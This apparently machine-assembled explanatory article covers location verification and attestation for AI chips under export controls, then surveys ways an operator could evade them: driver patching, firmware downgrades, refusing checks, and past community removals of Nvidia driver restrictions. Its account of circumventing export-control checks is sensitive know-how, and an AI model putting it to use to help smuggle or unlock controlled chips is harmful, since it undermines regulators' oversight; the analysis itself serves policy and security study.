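# Firmware and Driver Tampering Against Location and Attestation Checks on AI Chips

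## What a location check on an AI chip is, and what software it depends on

A location check on an AI chip is software that produces evidence of where the chip is, or that restricts the chip according to where it is. These chips are the large processors that companies use to train and run AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and most of those are designed by the American company Nvidia. Governments became concerned with the chips' location in 2022, when the United States began to restrict exports of the most advanced ones to China and smuggling followed. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cited an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that about 100,000 controlled GPUs reached China illegally in 2024, with a range of tens of thousands to a million. A regulator who approves a shipment to Malaysia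 has little means of knowing a year later whether the chips are still there.

Every location check involves an operator, who controls the server that holds the chip, and a verifier, an outside party such as the manufacturer or a regulator that receives and judges the chip's evidence. The check runs on the operator's machine and sends its evidence over the operator's network connection, and the operator may have a reason to falsify that evidence. How much the operator can falsify depends on which software the check needs and how much of that software the chip protects from the operator.

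### From challenge to distance

Satellite positioning is a poor way to locate a chip. GPS signals are unreliable inside data centers, and researchers have faked them with equipment costing about $200, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Internet addresses are no safer, since an operator can route traffic through another country. Brass and Aarne recommend measuring communication delay instead, and most later proposals do the same.

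The verifier runs or rents a set of landmark servers, ordinary computers in known places. A landmark sends the chip a challenge, typically a random number it has not used before. Software on the host (the computer that contains the GPU, with its own CPU and operating system) receives the challenge and passes it to the GPU. Code inside the GPU signs the number with a secret key that only this chip holds. The host software sends the signed reply back, and the landmark measures the round-trip time. Because no signal travels faster than light, this time gives a maximum distance between the chip and the landmark.

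Light in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if a signal's round trip between the chip and a landmark takes R milliseconds, the chip is at most D = 200 × R/2 kilometers from the landmark. IAPS gives an example based on real network measurements. A signal from a chip in Tokyo takes 4.665 milliseconds to reach a landmark in Osaka, which puts the chip within 933 kilometers of the landmark and rules out China. If the buyer resells the chip to a company in Shanghai, the one-way time rises to 24.24 milliseconds and the maximum distance to 4,848 kilometers. Many places besides Shanghai are within that distance, so the result does not prove that the chip is in China, but the verifier can no longer rule it out and has a reason to investigate.

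*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) writes the same bound as r = ½ρκc, where ρ is the round-trip time, c is the speed of light and κ is the fraction of that speed at which signals travel. An operator can increase ρ but cannot reduce it below the true travel time. A fast reply therefore shows that the chip is near the landmark, while a slow one may come from distance, congestion or deliberate stalling. A tight bound requires an honest landmark close by. The paper reports bounds of 79 kilometers for an Nvidia B200 in a region dense with landmarks and 298 kilometers for an older V100 whose nearest landmark was farther away.

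A later implementation outline, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, refines the method. Landmarks first ping one another to calibrate how delay relates to distance on the local networks. Each then measures the delay to the chip repeatedly, typically 20 times, and keeps the fastest result. Overlapping the circles around several landmarks narrows the chip's possible location. The verifier repeats the measurements over hours or days before treating a reading as suspicious. The outline cites research with median errors under 100 kilometers. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 20 miles at best, citing Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Either is accurate enough to distinguish most countries but not neighboring data centers.

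Some attacks don't require tampering with software. Private optical cable ("dark fiber") is faster than the congested public internet, so an operator who leases it can make a chip look closer than it would over an ordinary connection. The verifier can respond by basing the calculation on the speed of light in a vacuum, 300,000 kilometers per second, which no signal can exceed. This enlarges the circle in which the chip could be located. The Tokyo chip's maximum possible distance grows to about 1,400 kilometers, roughly the distance from Osaka to Shanghai. IAPS expects that this stricter assumption would often fail to clear chips that are in fact nearby, perhaps in more than half of cases.

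### Keys, signatures, hashes and fuses

Timing a reply is useful only if the reply comes from the right chip. Otherwise, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* describes, a server in a forbidden country could forward the challenge to a compliant machine elsewhere and return that machine's quick reply. The check therefore uses cryptography to tie the reply to one chip.

It starts with a pair of keys, which are two mathematically linked numbers. The holder keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. This is secure only if nobody can work out the private key from the public one.

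A digital signature is a value computed from a message and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed the message and that it has not changed since. For a location check, the manufacturer gives each chip its own private key at the factory and vouches for the matching public key in a signed certificate. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told AI Frontiers that, according to Nvidia's public documents, the private key is on the silicon die, where it is very small and difficult to remove.

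A hash is a short, fixed-length value computed from a file of any size. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. Comparing hashes is therefore enough to tell whether two copies of a large piece of software are identical.

The same tools protect the chip's own software. Firmware is software that runs on processors inside the chip or on its board, not on the host's CPU. The manufacturer signs the firmware, and a chip with secure boot will not run it at start-up if the signature is invalid. Under measured boot, the chip also records hashes of the firmware it loaded. In a process called attestation, it can later send those hashes to a verifier in a signed report that proves its identity and state. All of this assumes that the root of trust, which is the first code to run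 and the hardware beneath it, is correct.

Fuses, which are one-time-programmable bits, make some of these decisions permanent. A fuse can change from 0 to 1 but never back, whatever software the chip later runs. Manufacturers use fuses to fix keys and settings, and to block old firmware. Each firmware release has a security version number, and the fuses record the lowest number the chip will accept, which manufacturers can raise but not lower.

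### The software at each step

| Layer | Where it runs | Part in the check |
|---|---|---|
| Host agent | Host CPU | Talks to the verifier over the network |
| Management and attestation libraries | Host CPU | Fetch readings and signed evidence from the GPU |
| Driver | Host CPU | Carries messages between host software and the GPU |
| GPU firmware | Processors inside the chip | Handles the request and signs the reply |
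| Video BIOS and boot code | Board memory and the chip | Start the GPU and bring up its firmware |
| Root of trust | Fixed code, keys and fuses in the silicon | Supplies the starting point for every signature check |

Nvidia's *Architecture*, a page of technical documentation, describes the host half of this chain for Fleet Intelligence, the company's monitoring service. Readings pass from the GPU to the driver, a library called NVML, a monitoring program called DCGM, and finally the agent, which exports them. Nvidia's *RPM Installation* also lists a separate attestation toolkit as a requirement. All of this software is on the operator's disk. If DCGM becomes unavailable, the GPU readings that depend on it degrade, but other parts of the agent can keep running. A deliberate gap in the data may therefore look much like an ordinary fault to the verifier.

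The lower half of the software runs on the chip. IAPS judged that the security modules already inside Nvidia and AMD chips could probably support a location check after a firmware update, with an application to communicate with the landmarks. Recent Nvidia GPUs, for example, contain a GPU System Processor (GSP), which runs functions that the host driver used to perform. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) also proposes a firmware update, which would satisfy the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress that would require location verification on exported chips. A demonstration on Nvidia's H100 has succeeded, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

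The boundary between driver and firmware is the most important one in the table. Most GPUs cannot exchange messages with a landmark themselves, so the host's CPU does it for them. *Location Verification for AI Chips* says the CPU should only relay messages that the accelerator has signed, and that nothing on the host should be able to copy the GPU's credentials or use them remotely. If these conditions hold, compromised host software can drop or delay messages but cannot forge them. Otherwise, a small server in Singapore could answer on behalf of a GPU in Shenzhen. Resetting the host's clock does not help an attacker, because the landmark does the timing.

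The chip also has to produce its signature during the timed exchange. If it proves its identity once and then leaves the host to answer the pings, the check locates the host rather than the chip. Signing during the exchange makes the check somewhat less precise, because every extra millisecond the firmware takes to reply adds 100 kilometers to the upper limit on the chip's distance.

### Reporting and blocking

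Some location checks only report evidence to the verifier, and the chip computes at full speed whatever the evidence shows. Others stop or slow the chip when the check fails or does not take place. IAPS calls this "region locking" and mentions a milder form that limits certain capabilities, such as the bandwidth of the links between chips, until the owner explains the irregularity.

All location checks now deployed at scale only report where a chip is. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* notes that Nvidia could not switch off its GPUs if its tool showed they were in China. A report has an effect only if someone acts on it, and AI Frontiers describes the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, as badly underfunded.

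Blocking removes that dependence but creates other difficulties. Every false alarm causes an outage for an honest customer. The chip must also reliably track how long ago it last passed a check, and keeping time securely on a chip is itself difficult. The implementation outline advises against throttling or deactivating chips until the verification system has proved accurate and secure, and says that blocking might need tamper-resistant hardware in future designs.

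Tampering with a check that reports a chip's location lets an attacker send a false location or gives them an excuse for not reporting. If the check instead blocks the chip from working, tampering restores the ability to use it, which is all of the chip's value to a smuggler.

### Why the owner is a harder adversary than an intruder

Most computer security protects a machine's owner from outsiders. A remote intruder has to find a flaw, use it to gain administrator rights, and stay hidden from people who can reinstall the system at any time. An operator already has administrator rights, chooses the operating system and driver version, and decides which network connections the server may open. The operator also configures the host's security features, so they offer the verifier little protection.

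Physical possession also lets the operator remove the board, rewrite its memory chips, and probe it with laboratory equipment. The operator can work without interruption and, with a few spare GPUs, can destroy some while learning. Once the operator finds a method that needs only software, they can repeat it on thousands of identical chips with almost no effort, whereas opening each chip by hand is harder to scale.

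IAPS borrows a three-part scale from the Center for a New American Security that sorts operators by how much they will spend on attacks and how much they fear discovery. Minimally adversarial operators, such as a US technology company, spend little and greatly fear discovery. Covertly adversarial operators, such as a shell company, will spend substantial sums but still want to stay hidden. Openly adversarial operators, such as a hostile state, spend heavily and do not care who knows. Forgery matters mainly to covert operators, who need the verifier to keep believing that the chips are in, for example, a Malaysian data center. If a check only reports location, an openly adversarial operator does not need to forge anything because it can switch the check off.

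### Four kinds of tampering

Altering means changing the software that performs the check, or the settings it reads, while leaving the rest in place. An operator might patch the driver, edit the host agent so that it reports false readings, or modify the Video BIOS (VBIOS), the firmware and settings on the GPU board that start the GPU. Signature checks can stop such changes inside the chip, but they protect the host much less because the operator controls whatever verifies the signatures there.

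An operator can replace the software with a different program that does the useful work without the check, such as a driver written by someone other than the manufacturer. Replacing the software takes far more labor than altering it, because somebody has to write the substitute and make it perform well, but the substitute contains none of the manufacturer's code.

In a downgrade, or rollback, the operator installs an older version of the genuine software that predates the check or contains a known flaw. The manufacturer signed that version, so its signature is valid, and only a rule against old versions can block it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that the H100 appears to have rollback protection, but judges it probably not secure enough for verifying a treaty and suggests that new chips could be necessary.

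The simplest way for an operator to avoid a location check is to never install the agent, block its connection, or keep the server off the internet. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* acknowledges that a host with physical control can cut the power or refuse to run the probe. Signatures don't help in these cases, because there is no response to sign. A missing response also doesn't prove that the operator is evading the check. Ordinary firewalls block the pings that a location check needs, so even a willing operator has to open a path for them, and a chip in a shipping crate cannot respond.

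Attackers can combine tampering methods. For example, an operator might downgrade the firmware to a release with a flaw and then use that flaw to alter what the chip runs.

### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence began as a maintenance tool. It shows data center companies the power draw, temperature, faults and software versions of their GPUs on one dashboard. When Nvidia described it in December 2025, it was an opt-in service that customers would install themselves. Nvidia also said that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. By May 2026, Nvidia had made the service generally available for free.

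A small program on the customer's server, called the host agent, collects readings and sends them to Nvidia's cloud service without changing anything on the machine. Nvidia (2026) publishes the agent's source code under the Apache 2.0 license, so customers can see exactly what data leaves their servers. But the license also allows anyone to modify and rebuild the program, and a verifier cannot tell from the published code which version a given server is running.

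On the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, the agent can also obtain signed evidence that a GPU is genuine and runs approved firmware. On the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, the agent works without this evidence. According to Nvidia's *Configuration*, the operator can set whether the attestation runs and how often, with once a day as the default.

The location estimate is based on communication delay. In a Reuters story carried by The Standard, an Nvidia official said the software would time its communication with servers that Nvidia runs, and would locate a chip about as well as other internet-based services can. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes a mix of latency and other readings. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* does not explain the estimate. It describes locations only as labels that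 the customer assigns to machines by grouping them into "compute zones", such as a data center or a country. The guide does not specify whether the GPU signs the messages that Nvidia times. If only the agent answers, the delay gives the location of the host server, and Nvidia has to assume that the GPU is in it.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neocloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. A neocloud is a company whose main business is renting out GPU computing. Nvidia says the requirement is meant to let customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. It said the tool covered over 100,000 data center GPUs, a modest number compared with the hundreds of thousands it says it runs in its own DGX Cloud. The company will also keep inspecting customer sites after delivery. Three days later, its chief executive told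 the Senate Banking Committee that Fleet Intelligence helps detect and prevent smuggling, but that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

Buyers have a reason to cooperate. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), an executive at International Computer Concepts, a server supplier with a hub in Malaysia, said his company would adopt the tool if that helped its customers get approval for GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported a similar incentive for cloud providers, which must join a monitoring program to qualify as official partners.

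Now that the tool is required rather than optional, a neocloud breaks a condition of supply if its GPUs never appear on the dashboard or disappear from it. The consequences are unclear. Voltgrid News pointed out that Nvidia had given no start date, no list of the chips covered and no penalty for operators that decline. The obligation falls on the neocloud, not on whoever ends up with the chip. A GPU that a neocloud quietly resells would drop out of the service, and someone at Nvidia or BIS would have to notice that it was missing and look for it.

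## Restrictions enforced in the driver, and how users removed them

A host-side restriction is a limit that exists only in software on the owner's computer, where the driver or another program blocks something the hardware can do. Nvidia has long used such restrictions to differentiate its products. Its GeForce cards, sold mainly to gamers, often contain the same silicon as its more expensive professional and data center cards, but the driver disables some features on the cheaper cards.

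Since at least 2014, owners have been removing restrictions enforced in the driver. Their track record is the best public evidence of how well a location check would work if the driver made the decisions.

### The cap on video encoding

Nvidia GPUs contain dedicated circuits, called NVENC, that compress video. A program that streams or records opens one encoding session for each video. On GeForce cards, the driver caps the number of simultaneous sessions, regardless of what the circuits can handle. According to Nvidia documentation quoted by the OBS Project, which makes streaming software, the hardware supports several sessions natively, loses almost no performance when switching between them, and is limited only by its speed and memory.

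Nvidia has also raised the cap without changing the hardware. An early increase brought it to three sessions, according to btarunr in *NVIDIA Silently Increases GeForce NVENC Concurrent Sessions Limit to 3*. Nvidia raised it to five in March 2023, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia Lifts Some Video Encoding Limitations from Consumer GPUs*. vMix, which makes video production software, ran 12 sessions at once on an RTX 5070 with the December 2025 driver, as it reported in *NVIDIA GeForce GPUs now support up to 12 NVENC hardware encodes* (2025). The company had found no mention of the change in the release notes.

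A public patch that removes the cap on simultaneous encoding streams was already circulating when Nvidia raised the cap in 2023, an increase covered in TechSpot's *Nvidia GeForce users can now encode more simultaneous streams*. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #NVENC* records that TechPowerUp later offered the patch as an option in its own driver installer and eventually dropped the "experimental" label. Nvidia responded by raising the cap rather than removing it, so that fewer people had a reason to patch.

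The number of active encoders is a separate limit from the session cap. The largest chip of the RTX 4090's generation has three encoders, and all three work on the professional RTX 6000 Ada, but Tom's Hardware notes that only two are active on the RTX 4090. Removing the session cap lets a user run more videos at once through those two encoders but does not activate the third.

### Code 43

A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs inside a real one, under the control of a program called a hypervisor. Some users run Linux on their computer and Windows in a virtual machine, and give Windows control of the GPU so they can play games. This is called GPU passthrough.

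In 2014, version 337.88 of Nvidia's driver began checking for signs of KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. If it found them, it stopped working and Windows displayed the error "Code 43". Looking Glass (2020), a project that makes software for KVM virtual machines, explains that the driver also checked the GPU model and blocked only cards missing from Nvidia's list of those supported in virtual machines, although the blocked cards worked normally outside a virtual machine.

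On June 1, 2014, while 337.88 was still the latest driver, the developer Alex Williamson, in *[RFC PATCH] kvm* (2014), proposed a workaround, an option that would hide KVM's identity from the virtual machine. His change touched about 30 lines of code, none of them Nvidia's. The driver ran unmodified, with its signature intact, but failed to detect KVM because the owner controlled the information available to it.

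Nvidia kept the check for almost seven years, while users kept lists of workarounds, and dropped it with driver 465.89, released on March 30, 2021. StorageReview wrote that the passthrough capability had always been in the silicon but Nvidia had not enabled it in the drivers. Nvidia still allowed only one virtual machine per GeForce card and directed anyone who wanted to share a card among several to its professional range, according to its support note, reproduced in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Officially Enables GPU Passthrough On GeForce Graphics Cards*.

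Established companies were less willing than hobbyists to bypass the restriction. When a customer asked Red Hat, a large Linux vendor, to add a workaround for Code 43 to an existing release of its system, an employee replied that as an Nvidia partner the company could not do so "in good faith" for unsupported cards. Red Hat was protecting a business relationship, not facing a technical obstacle, and the same concern would keep a reputable cloud company from patching out a location check.

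### Virtual GPUs

Sharing a card among several virtual machines requires vGPU, a feature Nvidia reserves for selected professional and data center boards. Less than two weeks after Nvidia removed the Code 43 restriction, enthusiasts had vGPU running on GeForce cards too. Subramaniam (2021), in *Hack allows unlocking GPU virtualization functionality on consumer NVIDIA cards*, reported the modification on April 12 and listed the GPUs it supported.

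According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Virtualization Unlocked On Gaming GPUs via Hack*, the silicon in gaming GPUs supported vGPU and only software blocked it, so unlocking it was a matter of time and effort. Doing so could save users thousands of dollars, the price of a professional card.

Nvidia relented on passthrough but not on vGPU. In *vGPU for consumer hardware*, a later thread on the company's developer forum, a user asked whether GeForce owners could have the feature. A reply explained that vGPU depends on software in both the host and the virtual machine, and that customers need a license to get that software and support for it. An enthusiast can do without the support, but a company that rents out virtual machines probably can't, so the license may restrain such companies more than the lock did.

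### Direct transfers between GPUs

The restriction that matters most for AI is on peer-to-peer transfer (P2P), which lets one GPU read or write the memory of another in the same server directly. GPUs training a model together must constantly combine their results. Without P2P, this data passes through the host's memory, which takes longer and uses twice the bandwidth.

Nvidia did not support peer-to-peer (P2P) transfers on the RTX 4090, but an early 2023 driver reported that they were available. When Puget Systems, a workstation builder, tested pairs of the cards with that driver, P2P transfers ran at 54 gigabytes per second, against 31 through host memory, but the data arrived as zeros, and several training programs hung or crashed. An Nvidia representative responded to complaints in the forum thread *Standard nVidia CUDA tests fail with dual RTX 4090 Linux box*, saying that the 4090 did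 not support P2P and that future drivers would stop reporting that it did. Puget Systems retested in April 2023 with driver 525.105.17. P2P was off, transfers stayed at 31 gigabytes per second, and a training test that had previously failed finished in 77 seconds.

About a year later Tiny Corp., a startup that builds AI computers, released a modified driver that made P2P work on the 4090. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024), a paper on the weaknesses of US export controls, dates the release to June 2024. It must have been earlier, because a user had already switched to the modified driver when the forum thread closed in April. Removing this restriction was probably harder than removing the others. The corrupted transfers of early 2023 suggest that Tiny Corp. had to supply a working version of P2P as well as lift the block.

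Nvidia's Linux driver consists of kernel modules, which run inside the core of the operating system, and libraries, which run alongside ordinary programs. Nvidia publishes the source code of its open kernel modules with every driver release, under licenses that permit modification, so anyone with a recent GPU can change and rebuild that part of the driver.

Gupta and colleagues described the P2P limit as "soft locked" in the driver and warned that software like Tiny Corp.'s could make Chinese data centers built from gaming cards more effective. Two years later, *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) documented a Chinese laboratory doing this. The team trained a two-billion-parameter language model at Tsinghua University on up to 96 RTX 5090s, partly because policy and cost had put Nvidia's newest data center chips out of reach. Nvidia does not support P2P on the RTX 5090 either, and according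 to a reply on its forum, in *P2P issue using two RTX 5090 GPUs*, the feature is reserved for professional and data center products.

With a modified version of Nvidia's open driver and some changes to the servers' settings, the team measured these gains:

| Measurement | Standard driver | Modified driver |
|---|---|---|
| One-way transfer between two GPUs | 31.5 GB/s | 56 GB/s |
| Two-way transfer between two GPUs | 32 GB/s | 111 GB/s |
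| Delay per transfer | 14.3 microseconds | 0.4 microseconds |
| Combining results across eight GPUs | 14.75 GB/s | 27.34 GB/s |
| Combining results across 24 GPUs in three servers | 8.87 GB/s | 19.93 GB/s |

For the last row, the team had to remove another restriction. Nvidia also blocks gaming cards from using GPUDirect RDMA, a feature that speeds up communication between servers by letting a card exchange data directly with a network adapter. The block was in a driver library for which the team had no source code, but they removed it with a very small change to the compiled file. Keeping the code closed therefore gave little protection. Nvidia's license terms had some effect, because Luo and colleagues cite them as the reason for withholding the details.

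The team removed two restrictions in the driver but left a third limit in place. They say the RTX 5090's Tensor Cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI, are artificially held to half speed for the kind of calculation that training needs. They report no way around this limit, and their efficiency figures treat the halved speed as the maximum. The team was skilled and had a strong reason to double its computing power, yet it planned its training around the limit, which suggests that Nvidia enforces it somewhere harder to reach.

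### Why driver signing does not bind the owner

Operating systems can check drivers for tampering. By default, Windows loads a kernel driver only if its signature meets Microsoft's rules. Many Linux distributions apply a similar rule to kernel modules when the computer's own secure boot is on. A modified driver no longer matches its original signature, so these systems should reject it.

Operating systems that require signed drivers reject modified ones unless the administrator overrides the check. Driver signing is meant to stop malicious software from entering the kernel without the owner's knowledge, and the owner installed the operating system that enforces it. Windows has an official mode for loading drivers that haven't been signed yet, because developers need to test them first. Linux lets administrators add their own signing key to the list the computer trusts, after which it accepts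 a modified driver signed with that key just as it accepts Nvidia's. They can also build a kernel that doesn't check signatures.

Secure boot on an ordinary server doesn't change this. It checks that the machine's owner trusts the operating system, but the owner can usually turn secure boot off or replace its keys, because customers expect to install whatever system they like. The owner also doesn't need a stolen or leaked signing certificate, which people use to attack somebody else's machine.

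The barrier is weak in practice. TechPowerUp's driver installer, which offers the encoding patch, also has a setting that automatically clicks through the Windows warning about unsigned drivers. The warning leaves the decision to the person at the computer, who in this case wants the modified driver installed.

Signing also covers less than it appears to. Williamson's workaround left the driver untouched, so even perfect signature enforcement would not have detected it. Rules for kernel modules don't extend to the libraries outside the kernel, where Luo and colleagues made their second change. A signature on a host driver also doesn't show that the driver is the latest version, and installing an older one is routine maintenance. In the RTX 4090 thread, *Standard nVidia CUDA tests fail with dual RTX 4090 Linux box*, one user asked how to go back from driver series 530 to 525 because the fix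 had appeared in 525 first. If a manufacturer adds a location check to a new driver, owners can avoid it by using an older driver, unless their GPUs are too new to run on one.

### How far the comparison with location checks holds

These cases suggest that some designs for location checks involving the driver would fail within about a year. A well-designed check differs from them because someone other than the owner expects a signed reply from the GPU. In all four cases, the result only had to satisfy the owner, whose video encoded or whose virtual machine started. This was true even of vGPU, for which Nvidia sells a license, because the software only had to run on the owner's machine.

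A location check of the kind *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends has to satisfy a remote verifier, and a rewritten driver cannot forge the GPU's signature. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore treats extraction of the chip's private key as the main security issue for this approach, because a different chip with the key could answer in the original's place. None of the community patches did anything comparable to extracting a key. The skills that defeated Code 43 would only let an operator stop the GPU from answering such a check, and the verifier can notice a missing answer.

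The comparison is much closer when the host produces the evidence. Suppose the verifier relies on readings that the driver passes to a monitoring agent without a signature from the GPU. An operator could modify the driver to report false readings about the GPU, much as Williamson misled Nvidia's driver about the machine it ran on. The agent would pass the false readings on as normal.

The parallel is closest when the host also enforces the result. If a driver stopped the GPU from computing after a failed or missed check, the operator could use a driver that left out the stop, without having to convince the verifier of anything. That is the same task as removing the encoding cap, and there is no good reason to expect it to take longer. A region lock has to act inside the chip to have a chance of working, and Nvidia has since moved many of the driver's functions onto a processor there.

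Both sides also put less effort into these limits than they would into a location check. Most of the people who removed them were enthusiasts who wanted to avoid buying a more expensive card, whereas a smuggler with thousands of data center GPUs could pay a team of engineers for months. Nvidia doesn't seem to have tried very hard to stop them. It could afford to lose a few sales to hobbyists as long as large customers obeyed their licenses, and it dropped Code 43. A manufacturer under legal pressure would presumably try harder, but on the host that would mean hiding the check better in software that the operator can still inspect and replace.

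## Secure boot: how a chip refuses unsigned firmware

Signing a host driver does not stop the operator from running a modified one, because the operator controls the software that checks the signature. The code that starts secure boot, however, is built into the chip's silicon, so the operator cannot replace it. If the manufacturer puts a location check in the chip's firmware, secure boot is meant to stop the operator from removing it.

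Nvidia publishes little about its boot code, so the steps are easier to follow in Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust that companies can build into their own chips. AMD, Microsoft and Nvidia contributed to its specification. The *Caliptra* documentation from CHIPS Alliance, the open-source hardware group that hosts the project, describes the boot code down to individual fuses.

### From boot code to the next stage

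When a chip powers on, its security processor starts running code from read-only memory (ROM). The manufacturer fixes the contents of this memory when it makes the chip, and nobody can change them afterwards. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data center hardware designs, requires an unchangeable first stage that authenticates the code after it. But any mistake in the ROM stays in every chip already made. For this reason, the designers of OpenTitan, an open root of trust, keep its ROM as simple as possible, according to the project's *Secure Boot*. The ROM does a little setup, checks the next stage and jumps to it.

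The boot code also needs a way to determine which signatures to accept. Caliptra uses fuses to store a 384-bit hash that covers a list of the manufacturer's public keys. Storing the keys themselves could take far more fuses. One type that Caliptra supports is 2,592 bytes long, so four of them would need about 83,000 fuses. The firmware image includes the public keys, and the ROM hashes the key information and compares the result with the stored hash. This is as secure as storing the keys in fuses. If one key is compromised, the manufacturer can revoke it by setting another fuse and sign later firmware with the next key on the list.

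Besides the keys, a Caliptra image contains a short header, a table of contents and the firmware. The manufacturer signs only the header, which contains a hash of the table of contents. The table of contents contains a hash of each piece of firmware. One signed header therefore protects the whole image, and the ROM has fewer signatures to verify at each start.

The ROM verifies the header's signature, then hashes the table of contents and each piece of firmware and compares the results with the recorded hashes. If any check fails at power-on, the ROM reports an error and does not run the firmware. If every check passes, the ROM locks the registers and memory areas that later code must not change, leaves the next stage a table of the information it needs, and jumps to that stage's first instruction. Engineers call this stage the first mutable code because it is the first code the manufacturer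 can still update.

Later stages can check and start further firmware in the same way, forming a chain of trust in which each layer guarantees that the next can be trusted. NVIDIA's *Understanding Security* identifies the boot ROM and fuses programmed by NVIDIA as the start of this chain in its automotive chips.

### The acceptance condition

For one piece of firmware, the rule comes down to four tests, and the chip runs the firmware only if all four succeed:

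Accept ⇔ [H(K) = F] and [Verify(K, H(M), S) = true] and [H(B) = h] and [v ≥ v_min]

| Symbol | Meaning | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| H | Hash function | Built into the chip |
| K | Public key for checking the signature | Firmware image |
| F | Hash of the approved key | Fuses |
| M | Signed header | Firmware image |
| S | Manufacturer's signature on the header | Firmware image |
| B | The firmware code itself | Firmware image |
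| h | Hash that the code should have | Firmware image, protected by M |
| v | Security version number of the firmware | Firmware image, protected by M |
| v_min | Lowest version number the chip accepts | Fuses |

Verify is true only if S is a signature of the hash of M, made with the private key that matches K. Caliptra's procedure has more steps, because it checks a list of keys and passes through the table of contents, but each step either serves one of these tests or checks that the key has not been revoked.

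Of the values compared, only F and v_min are stored in the chip. The rest arrive in a file that the operator can edit. Suppose an operator wants to remove a location check from the firmware. Changing even one instruction in B changes H(B), so it no longer equals h. The operator can write the new hash into the image, but that changes the signed header, so S is no longer a valid signature. The operator can then sign the altered header with their own private key and replace K with the matching public key. The new signature is valid, but H(K) no longer equals F, and the operator cannot rewrite the fuses to hold a hash of their choice.

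To get past secure boot, an operator needs the manufacturer's private key, a mistake in the checking code, or a genuine signed image that suits them. The version test rejects genuine images that are too old, but Caliptra lets manufacturers disable it with a fuse if they prefer to manage old versions elsewhere. Secure boot also assumes that the processor executes its instructions correctly. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren and Krachenfels, 2021) showed that voltage faults could defeat the check on AMD's security processors.

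### The order of start-up on Nvidia's data center GPUs

NVIDIA has authenticated the firmware on its data center GPUs since the Volta generation. At first it used AES, with the same secret key creating and checking the authentication code, so the chip had to contain that key. Turing and Ampere, the next two generations, added encrypted firmware, a way to revoke firmware, and defenses against deliberately induced faults. Hopper, the generation of the H100, added a root of trust on the GPU die.

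Nvidia has published the order in which Hopper's security components start, but only in a reply on its developer forum, in the 2024 thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?* According to the reply, the order is roughly an external root-of-trust chip (if the board has one), the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), the GSP, and then a processor called SEC2. The last three are small processors on the GPU die, separate from the circuits that do AI calculations.

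The external chip is a CEC1736, a security controller made by Microchip. It controls the on-board flash memory that stores the GPU's firmware, and it authenticates firmware updates. According to Nvidia's product brief for the H100 NVL, quoted in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024), the chip authenticates the contents of the GPU's firmware memory before allowing the GPU to boot. The brief also lists rollback protection and key revocation among the chip's functions.

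FSP is the root of trust inside the GPU. It starts from its own boot ROM as soon as the GPU has power, and runs independently of the host's CPU. On boards with the external chip, both that chip and FSP's boot ROM check FSP's firmware. According to the main Caliptra specification from CHIPS Alliance (2024), a physical attacker with reasonable skill can bypass the checks of a separate chip on the board, while a root of trust inside the main chip is much harder to defeat. An operator with physical access who got around the external chip would therefore still have to get altered firmware past FSP.

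The GSP starts next and runs a large program called the GSP Resource Manager (GSP-RM), which initializes the GPU and manages its resources. A manufacturer might put a location check here if the check has to communicate with the driver. SEC2 starts last in the published order. It mainly serves confidential computing, a mode that protects a customer's data from the server's owner, and in that mode it verifies and decrypts material arriving from the host.

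### What the host driver does

The external chip and FSP complete their own checks without help from the driver. The driver then triggers the start of the GSP. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the process on a server with eight H100s by adding monitoring code to Nvidia's open kernel driver. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the same exchange for nova-core, a newer open driver. Together they give this sequence:

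1. The driver waits until FSP signals that it has finished its own secure boot.
2. The driver takes two signed programs from the files supplied with its release and places them in the host's memory. One is GSP-RM. The other is a small program called GSP-FMC, the GSP's first mutable code.
3. The driver sends FSP a message containing the memory address of GSP-FMC, together with a hash, a public key and a signature.
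4. FSP copies GSP-FMC, verifies the signature and starts the program.
5. GSP-FMC copies GSP-RM into the GPU's memory, verifies it and starts it.

The driver delivers programs to the chip. The operator can rewrite the driver, as Tiny Corp. and the Tsinghua team did to enable direct transfers between gaming cards, but FSP or GSP-FMC should still reject any program that Nvidia did not sign. The host's memory is unprotected, so the operator could also try to change a program there after the driver has announced it. Copying the program first and then checking the copy prevents this, because later changes to the original have no effect.

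The operator still chooses which signed release the driver delivers. Nvidia normally bundles GSP firmware with the driver, so an operator who installs an older driver usually supplies older firmware too. A location check that Nvidia added to this firmware would therefore reach existing GPUs only if their operators installed the update.

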